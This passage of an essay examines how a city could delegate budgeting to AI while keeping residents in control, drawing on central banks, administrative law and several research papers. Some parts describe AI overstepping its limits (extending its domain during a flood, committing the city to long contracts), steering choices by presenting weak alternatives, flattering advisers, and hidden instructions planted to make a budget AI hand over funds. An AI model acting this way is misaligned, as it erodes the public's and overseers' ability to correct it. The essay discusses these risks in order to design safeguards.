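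Oman is perhaps the closest of these cases to benevolent management. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Sultan Qaboos expanded Oman's public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think threats of revolt pushed rulers like Oman's to share the wealth, so even this generosity may have depended on citizens' leverage over their rulers.

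Omanis were far better off than Equatoguineans, but they didn't control who ruled them. When Qaboos died in 2020, the ruling family opened a letter in which he had named his successor, so Omanis depended on his judgment.

Norway kept both good services and self-government. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. But Norway had a stable democracy, a capable civil service and an active press before it found oil. The economist Steinar Holden, a former government adviser, doubts that countries without these can easily copy it. Norway's government also still needs a productive population, because about 70% of its revenue comes from sources other than oil.

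Alaska relies more heavily on resource wealth than Norway does. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, and for decades oil paid for most of the state's general spending. Since 1982 the state has also paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut that payment roughly in half to help close a budget gap. The state constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

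Alaskans could at least vote in response, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised much larger dividends, though the legislature still paid less than the old formula called for. If the imaginary city's AI cut its $1,000 payment, residents under full delegation wouldn't have even this imperfect remedy.

### Would owning wealth be enough?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson offers the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. He accepts that most people could lose influence once their labor has no value but doubts that everyone would. If AIs own nothing, the income they produce goes to their owners, who can use AI to invest it well. Unless AIs pursue the wrong aims, Davidson expects a few people to hold most of the power. His objection weakens the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but residents of the city who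 own no shares could still lose their influence.

To protect people without shares, Davidson suggests that the state could give everyone a single sum of money, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income then wouldn't depend on yearly government payments. Kulveit replied that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them. A coauthor added that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. Davidson's plan is better than a yearly payment, because confiscating property is usually harder than reducing a benefit. But it would work best where people could still vote out a government that tried to confiscate their investments.

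Kulveit also doubts that people with formal power will keep real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. People could likewise remain the legal owners of an economy that they no longer direct. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power gradually and peacefully, because Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament and a revolution removed James II.

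The objection is right about the violence, but the history also shows why leverage matters. Charles had to recall Parliament in 1640 because he needed money for a war, and its members used that need to demand concessions. If he had owned an oil field or a fleet of machines that earned enough to pay his soldiers, he could have ruled without Parliament for longer.

### Would truthful AI advisers help?

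Davidson's most hopeful argument is that people with truthful AI advisers would foresee the danger. A few governments and companies lead in AI, so their heads could coordinate to stop a process that would eventually disempower them too. Davidson also thinks people can deal with many of these problems as they appear, since a gradual loss of control gives them time to understand it.

One of the paper's authors agreed that truthful advisers might be enough to prevent coordination failures, but asked why today's leaders so often choose bad advisers. People may prefer an adviser that flatters them, and companies may sell what people prefer. Davidson works through such a scenario and finds it more convincing than expected, though still unlikely. Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the institution, elected leaders may end up approving whatever it recommends. If it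 serves the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with other AIs. In the imaginary city, such a delegate would be most useful early. In year three it could warn a resident that the city had stopped replacing its analysts, and in year five that the new contracts would bind the city for twenty years. If voters had kept the power to intervene, they could act on those warnings. By year ten the delegate might describe their situation perfectly, but that wouldn't give them control of the accounts.

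A second AI could also replace many of the missing staff. If the city obtained the records, a rival system might write a usable budget in days, so Sahoo's claim that recovery becomes infeasible seems too strong. Residents would then depend on a different AI, but they would still have real control if they could replace one manager with another, much as voters control a mayor's office without running it. The ability to switch would give them little protection if the same company ran both systems, or if the first AI had to approve the transfer.

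## Which forms of delegation leave a people in charge?

Democracies already hand important decisions to officials voters can't remove. Central banks are the most developed example, and the rules that govern them offer a starting point for a city that wants an AI's help without losing control of its budget.

### How a central bank gets its power

A central bank sets the interest rate that guides what other banks charge for loans. Politicians like low rates before an election, because cheap loans create jobs quickly and inflation slowly. But businesses and unions know this. If they expect a cut, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Few people believe a politician who promises not to cut rates before an election, but it is easier to believe an official who can't lose her job for being unpopular.

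The Bank of England is an example of bounded delegation, though to people instead of an AI. An act of Parliament gave it control of interest rates in 1998. The government sets the goal, now 2% inflation, and a committee of nine votes on the rate. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in an open letter. Nobody elects the governor, but anyone can compare inflation with the target, and Parliament can change the law.

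Paul Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, drew on a career at the Bank of England to propose general conditions for giving power to a body that politicians don't control from day to day:

- The public has broadly settled what it wants the body to achieve.
- Politicians can't make a believable promise to pursue that goal themselves.
- The body won't make big choices about distribution or basic values, such as those involved in tax and social security.

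Tucker also wants the legislature to set a clear goal after public debate, in terms that let people monitor progress. The body given the delegated power should publish the principles it will follow and disclose enough for the legislature to decide whether to keep, amend or abolish the arrangement.

Tucker argues that expertise alone doesn't justify delegation, because experts could give politicians public advice instead. This weakens the most common argument for an AI manager. Even very good forecasts are only a reason to listen to an AI. Taking a decision away from elected officials requires a further reason, such as their habit of putting off pipe repairs until after the next election.

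But politicians struggle to keep promises in almost every area of government. The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* warns that this difficulty alone could justify delegating nearly everything, and notes that the economist Alan Blinder once floated the idea. The ban on delegating big distributive choices is therefore an important limit.

### Where to park an ambulance

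A strict ban on distributive choices would rule out most of an AI manager's job, because even small technical decisions favor somebody. Suppose the city's AI has one extra ambulance to station. It would reach 60,000 households two minutes sooner from downtown, or 15,000 households six minutes sooner from the edge of the city, where waits are longest. An AI that minimizes the average wait would choose downtown, which saves 120,000 household-minutes rather than 90,000. An AI that minimizes the longest wait would choose the edge.

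Central banks face the same difficulty, since higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* argues that monetary policy now affects distribution so much that a strict ban on such effects would end central bank independence. The paper considers this as undesirable as leaving the effects unchecked, and calls for other solutions.

One solution is to distinguish distributive effects from distributive choices. A bank that raises rates to bring inflation down to 2% affects savers and borrowers without choosing which of them deserves more. A council could put its AI in a similar position by deciding beforehand that those who have waited longest come first. If the council had chosen the worst-off rule for dividing 100 units between A and B, the AI would only have had to calculate the shares.

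The council would have to settle every large trade-off in this way, and legislatures often don't. As Tucker notes, American law requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, without ranking these goals. A new chair can then change policy by changing the emphasis. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book in The American Interest, says that when Congress gives an agency conflicting goals, it only relocates the conflict. If a council gave an AI goals like these, a software update could change the city's priorities without a vote.

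### When the overseers can't keep up

Legislators can oversee a central bank because, with help from staff economists, they can judge its performance for themselves. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what would happen if an AI ruler were so much more capable than the people it governed that they could no longer judge its performance. In this hypothetical, the AI has a limited domain, people can legally override it, its authority needs regular renewal, and it at least tries to do its job.

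Rost applies six tests: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the AI, freedom from domination, limits on the AI's scope, and whether society could cope if it failed. The arrangement has deep problems with four of them. Better institutions might solve the problems of scope and failure, but Rost thinks solving those of legitimacy and domination would require new political theory. People can't assess reasons they can't follow, and a legal right to override the AI does little for them if they can't use it in practice.

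Accountability also becomes more fragile when the AI is far more capable. A central bank can keep its reasoning secret and still have to answer to legislators who can replace its leaders, but the checks on such an AI all depend on the same overseers' understanding. Three independent checks that each miss a fifth of serious errors would together miss fewer than 1%. They would together miss a fifth if they all failed on the same errors because the overseers didn't understand them.

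The AI's domain could also grow, and Rost describes three ways. The council might hand over roads because the AI has run ambulances so well. The AI might exceed its limits during a flood, and the council might approve afterwards because it worked. Or the AI might start managing traffic lights on the grounds that traffic slows ambulances. Rost suggests a different remedy for each: limits that are hard to change, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent referee for disputed boundaries.

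Rost's bleakest conclusions assume that people couldn't follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it. Rost concedes that the verdict on legitimacy changes if people only lack the right tools. A city budget is probably closer to this easier case. Residents can time ambulances and count open libraries without understanding how the AI chose between them. Rost suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by results.

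### Lessons from administrative law

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) is more hopeful, because American law already deals with agencies that know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them. The paper is about using AI to govern AI, but the legal rules it draws on would also suit an AI managing a budget. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. The agency has to let the public comment on new rules and give its actual reasons for a decision, not ones it came up with later. Courts can check whether the agency considered the evidence, even if they can't tell whether it reached the right answer.

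Before closing a library branch, the city's AI would have to publish the plan and respond to comments. A judge could block the closure if the AI had ignored that the nearest other branch was two bus rides away. Caputo would also require an accountable person to approve very large changes.

These procedures are practical, but an AI could satisfy some of them too easily. Writing reasons takes officials time, which discourages careless decisions, but an AI could answer 50,000 comments overnight without changing its plan. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) adds that language models are very good at producing plausible justifications for almost anything, so their explanations of their own choices are unreliable. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting AI systems will eventually reveal an AI's reasons better than anyone can learn an official's. Rost judges that current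 tools identify individual features of a model but don't explain its decisions.

A right to object can also be weaker than it looks. Rost recounts that 12 national parliaments forced a review of a proposed European Union law in 2012 by objecting to it. The European Commission could legally have gone ahead with the proposal. It withdrew it, but said it did so because member governments didn't support it.

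### Decisions that need a person

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that some decisions should not be delegated to AI, however capable it becomes. This "non-delegable core" covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. A person must take part in making each of these decisions and answer for it. It isn't enough for a person to have written the AI's rules, or for a second AI to check the first, because neither makes a person responsible for the decision.

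They accept that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but object that an algorithm can't bear responsibility. They also expect the pressure to delegate to grow as AI improves, because people will have less reason to overrule it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed human review step by step.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2016. It let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, as long as they were warned about its limitations and didn't let it determine the sentence. Rost doubts that this distinction would hold if programs were far more capable than judges, because judges could no longer form an independent view.

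The main difficulty with the non-delegable core is its size. Taxes and fines pay for almost everything a city does, so "coercive power" could cover the whole budget. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each area to later work.

Human review also takes time. Suppose 40,000 people a year apply for housing aid. If a caseworker spends two hours on each application and works 1,600 hours a year, the city needs 50 caseworkers. At three minutes per application, it needs barely more than one, but that person would be approving the AI's decisions rather than making their own. A reasonable compromise is to let the AI approve applications and have people decide the 10,000 or so it would refuse. At two hours per application, that takes about 13 caseworkers. Auditors would still have to look for patterns across many cases, such as one neighborhood receiving too little aid. Engin and colleagues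 also require this kind of monitoring.

### A summary of what people want

Revel and Pénigaud consider whether an AI could work out the public's goals. The system would help thousands of people think through an issue, then read what they wrote and summarize where they agree and disagree. Revel and Pénigaud think this could reveal common ground that polls miss, because pollsters choose the questions. But they reject making the results binding.

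Revel and Pénigaud illustrate where that could lead with another Asimov story, "Franchise", in which a computer interviews one voter and then decides who will run the country. In an ordinary election, everyone can see that each ballot counts once, but nobody can check how a language model weighed the paragraph they wrote against a neighbor's. And if people come to regard the AI as wiser than they are, nobody will seem qualified to reject its conclusions. They therefore compare the AI's summaries to a compass, which helps people find their way but doesn't choose the route.

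This matters for bounded delegation because a council might let the AI infer the city's goals from residents' messages and then pursue those goals. The AI would then be setting the goals, even though they would seem to come from the residents.

The table compares the proposals. Tucker was writing about human officials, so his row applies his conditions to AI.

| Proposal | What an AI could do | What it could not do |
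|---|---|---|
| Tucker | Pursue a clear goal the public has settled, if politicians can't credibly commit to it | Make big choices about distribution or values |
| Rost | Possibly act where people can judge the results themselves | Hold power that its overseers can't evaluate |
| Caputo | Work out technical details under clear instructions and review | Settle the most important questions without close human direction |
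| Engin and colleagues | Advise on anything and decide routine matters | Decide alone on rights, coercion, irreversible steps or hard moral questions |
| Revel and Pénigaud | Help people discover what they want | Turn its summary into a binding decision |

### Costed options

The simplest way to put these ideas into practice is to have the AI prepare options and people choose among them. The council tells the AI how much it must save. The AI publishes several plans, showing what each would cost, who would gain or lose, and how uncertain the estimates are. After public hearings, the council votes, and the AI carries out the winning plan.

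This keeps the AI from setting the city's priorities. It also takes months, and the council will sometimes choose a worse plan. The greater danger is that the AI chooses which plans the council sees, so it could present the plan it prefers alongside two that nobody would accept. To prevent this, the city could require the AI to estimate the cost of any plan submitted by a council member or a group with 2,000 signatures. The plans should also be simple enough to explain, which players in the flower game seemed to value.

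The council won't have time to vote on everything. *AI Benefits Post 5*, an essay on who should distribute the wealth that AI produces, describes an intermediate option in which a group's recommendations are binding unless someone overrides them. The city could let small changes take effect after 30 days unless a council member objects. But then a change could take effect without any council member having read it.

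### Buterin's engine and steering wheel

In the 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to make human attention go further. AIs would do most of the work in an open competition, while people would supply a small amount of careful judgment.

A city could use this method to divide $10 million among 400 neighborhood projects. Anyone may enter an AI that proposes an amount for every project. After entries close, a jury of residents studies 20 projects chosen at random and decides how much each should get. The city then funds all 400 projects as proposed by the AI whose amounts for those 20 were closest to the jury's.

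Suppose three of the jury's projects deserve $40,000, $35,000 and $25,000. One AI proposes $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000, and another proposes $38,000, $40,000 and $22,000. In thousands of dollars, the first AI's errors are 10, 5 and 5, and their squares add up to 150. The second AI's errors are 2, 5 and 3, and their squares add up to 38, so it is ahead. Since no AI knows which projects the jury will pick, each has to assess every project well.

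Buterin's main worry about using one AI is manipulation. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, he predicted in September 2025 that applicants would hide instructions wherever the AI might read them, telling it to hand over all the money. If several AIs compete, one that falls for this trick will probably lose to one that doesn't.

However, the competition rewards AIs for predicting the jury's judgments, and the jury can be wrong. If jurors prefer attractive playgrounds to working drains, the winning AI will rank playgrounds above drains too. And if jurors ask a chatbot what to think, the city will only be measuring how well one AI predicts another.

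Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity* reports that Buterin returned to the problem of attention in 2026, when he opposed giving power directly to AI and proposed personal AI agents to help people vote in online organizations that manage shared funds. Such agents could help busy residents follow the budget, but a resident who always accepts the agent's advice has delegated the vote to it.

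### Two AIs from different companies

A city could get some of the benefits of competition with only two AIs, supplied by rival companies. One would write the budget and the other would check it, and they would swap roles each year. A company that secretly changed its AI would risk being exposed by its rival, and the city could switch suppliers without starting again. Rost likewise suggests that several AIs checking one another might reduce the danger of relying on a single system.

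The city would have to pay for both. It would also need people to settle disagreements, since otherwise Engin and colleagues' objection to one AI reviewing another would apply. If the AIs disagree about 30 of the budget's 600 lines, the staff could examine those 30 closely. But both AIs may make the same errors in the other 570 because they learned from similar data. The staff should therefore check a random sample of those too. If they stop checking, the arrangement becomes a formality.

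### Powers that expire

Ancient Rome let a single official, the dictator, take full authority in an emergency, but for no more than six months. Rost cites the case of Cincinnatus, who in 458 BC dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and then resigned. A city could likewise give its AI authority for only two years at a time.

An expiry date helps because the delegation ends unless people act to continue it. Voters who are merely uneasy don't have to organize a campaign to remove the AI, and a council can't let the arrangement become permanent through neglect. But companies may charge more to serve a city that might soon change its manager, and some projects take longer than two years.

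Renewal becomes automatic if the city has nothing to replace the AI with. Before each renewal vote, city staff could therefore run payments for a month without it. Any contract that outlasts the AI's authority should require a separate council vote. Otherwise an AI in the last week of a two-year term could commit the city to twenty years of bus service.

### Decisions kept for practice

The capacity model from the discussion of Mill implies that people need to keep making a substantial share of decisions, even where the AI would do better. One way to ensure this is to let them run a whole service, such as parks. If parks cost $120 million a year and people run them 3% less efficiently than the AI would, this practice in making decisions costs $3.6 million a year, or less than $4 per resident.

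The practice has to involve real decisions. A city that lets residents choose only the color of the benches has kept almost none of that practice. Given the results from Sierra Leone, the city also shouldn't rely on practice alone.

### Closing the $100 million shortfall

The imaginary city could combine all of these measures. The costs below are invented but plausible for a city with a $1.5 billion general fund.

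The safeguards add about $10 million a year to the shortfall, so the city has to save $110 million. The added cost includes $3.6 million more for parks, $1.3 million for 13 caseworkers, $3 million for 20 budget analysts, and $2.1 million for the second AI, the auditors and the project jury.

| Area | Savings | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing, energy and staff schedules | $70 million | The AI, within the council's limits |
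| Libraries, housing programs and crisis teams | $25 million | The council, choosing among costed plans |
| Parks | $15 million | City staff and neighborhood meetings, without an AI draft |

In January the council sets limits on taxes, ambulance waits and cuts to any one district. In February one AI finds the $70 million and the other checks its work. Staff examine the lines on which the two AIs disagree, along with a random sample of the rest.

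In March the AI publishes three plans for the $25 million. Its cheapest plan closes four library branches and spares the crisis teams. A library group submits a fourth, which closes one branch and shortens hours at the others. The AI estimates that this plan will cost residents the equivalent of $1 million more in lost services. The council adopts it anyway, because members think every district should have a library. They may be making a mistake, but voters know the council is responsible for the decision.

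Residents settle the parks budget at neighborhood meetings in April. Buterin's method divides what remains of the small fund for neighborhood projects. When the budget takes effect, caseworkers decide whether to approve each proposed refusal of housing aid, and a resident who is refused can appeal to someone outside the department.

The council also needs to know when to step in. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes how an organization can transfer power to the public in stages. At first the public only gives advice. Later its decisions become binding, then certain events trigger a public decision automatically, and finally the public decides how decisions are made. The city could borrow the automatic trigger. If the longest ambulance waits grew by a minute, the council would have to vote on the AI's limits within 30 days, whether or not the mayor or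 the AI requested a vote. Only voters and the council can change which decisions the AI makes.

The AI's authority lasts two years. The city treasurer controls the accounts, and neither company can update its AI without the city's approval. If the council doesn't renew the arrangement, the 20 analysts take over with a budget they have already drafted. Elections remain the main way to correct mistakes, as "Liberalism Forever" argues they should be.

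People decide a little over a third of the cuts, measured by value. In the capacity model, that share is enough to preserve half of their ability only if the AI also tutors them. The city could increase the share by giving people another service to run, but this would reduce efficiency further.

This design could still become a formality. If the council picks the plan the AI recommends six years in a row, the AI may be giving good advice, or members may have stopped evaluating the plans themselves. Auditors could find out by planting a few errors in the AI's drafts before the staff and council review them, as airports test baggage screeners with false images of weapons. If reviewers miss most of the errors, the city should reduce the AI's authority until their reviews improve.

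The design also needs a council willing to pay about ten dollars per resident for it every year, including good years when cutting the 20 analysts looks like an easy way to save money.

### Irrevocable power and human control

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it considers giving them high-stakes power that people can't take back a much larger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it wants to avoid for now wherever possible. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Its reason resembles Kulveit and colleagues' argument that rulers have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse an order.

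The constitution guides the training of Anthropic's own models and doesn't bind governments or other companies. Its caution about irrevocable power applies to the present, and Anthropic leaves longer-term questions about humans and AI to wider institutions.

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a principle with no time limit, calling on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks,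 and the public should be confident that AI does good.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, not about AI that writes budgets. Still, a right to step in would rule out any full delegation that people couldn't reverse, even if 90% of voters had approved it. The principle is less clear about which humans should have control. If a city's AI obeyed only the company that built it, humans would be in control, but they wouldn't be the city's residents. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, which suggests he would reject that arrangement.

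The compact is still a proposal. In September 2026 the G20's members backed an American-led preference for using existing regulators rather than creating new ones, though TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that they remained divided over oversight and safety. The compact might fit that agreement, since none of the compact's four aims explicitly requires a new regulator.

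Both positions would be easiest to apply to an explicit decision to give an AI permanent power. The imaginary city lost much of its control less visibly, when it stopped replacing budget analysts and let the AI sign twenty-year contracts. A rule against irrevocable power would have to cover those decisions too.
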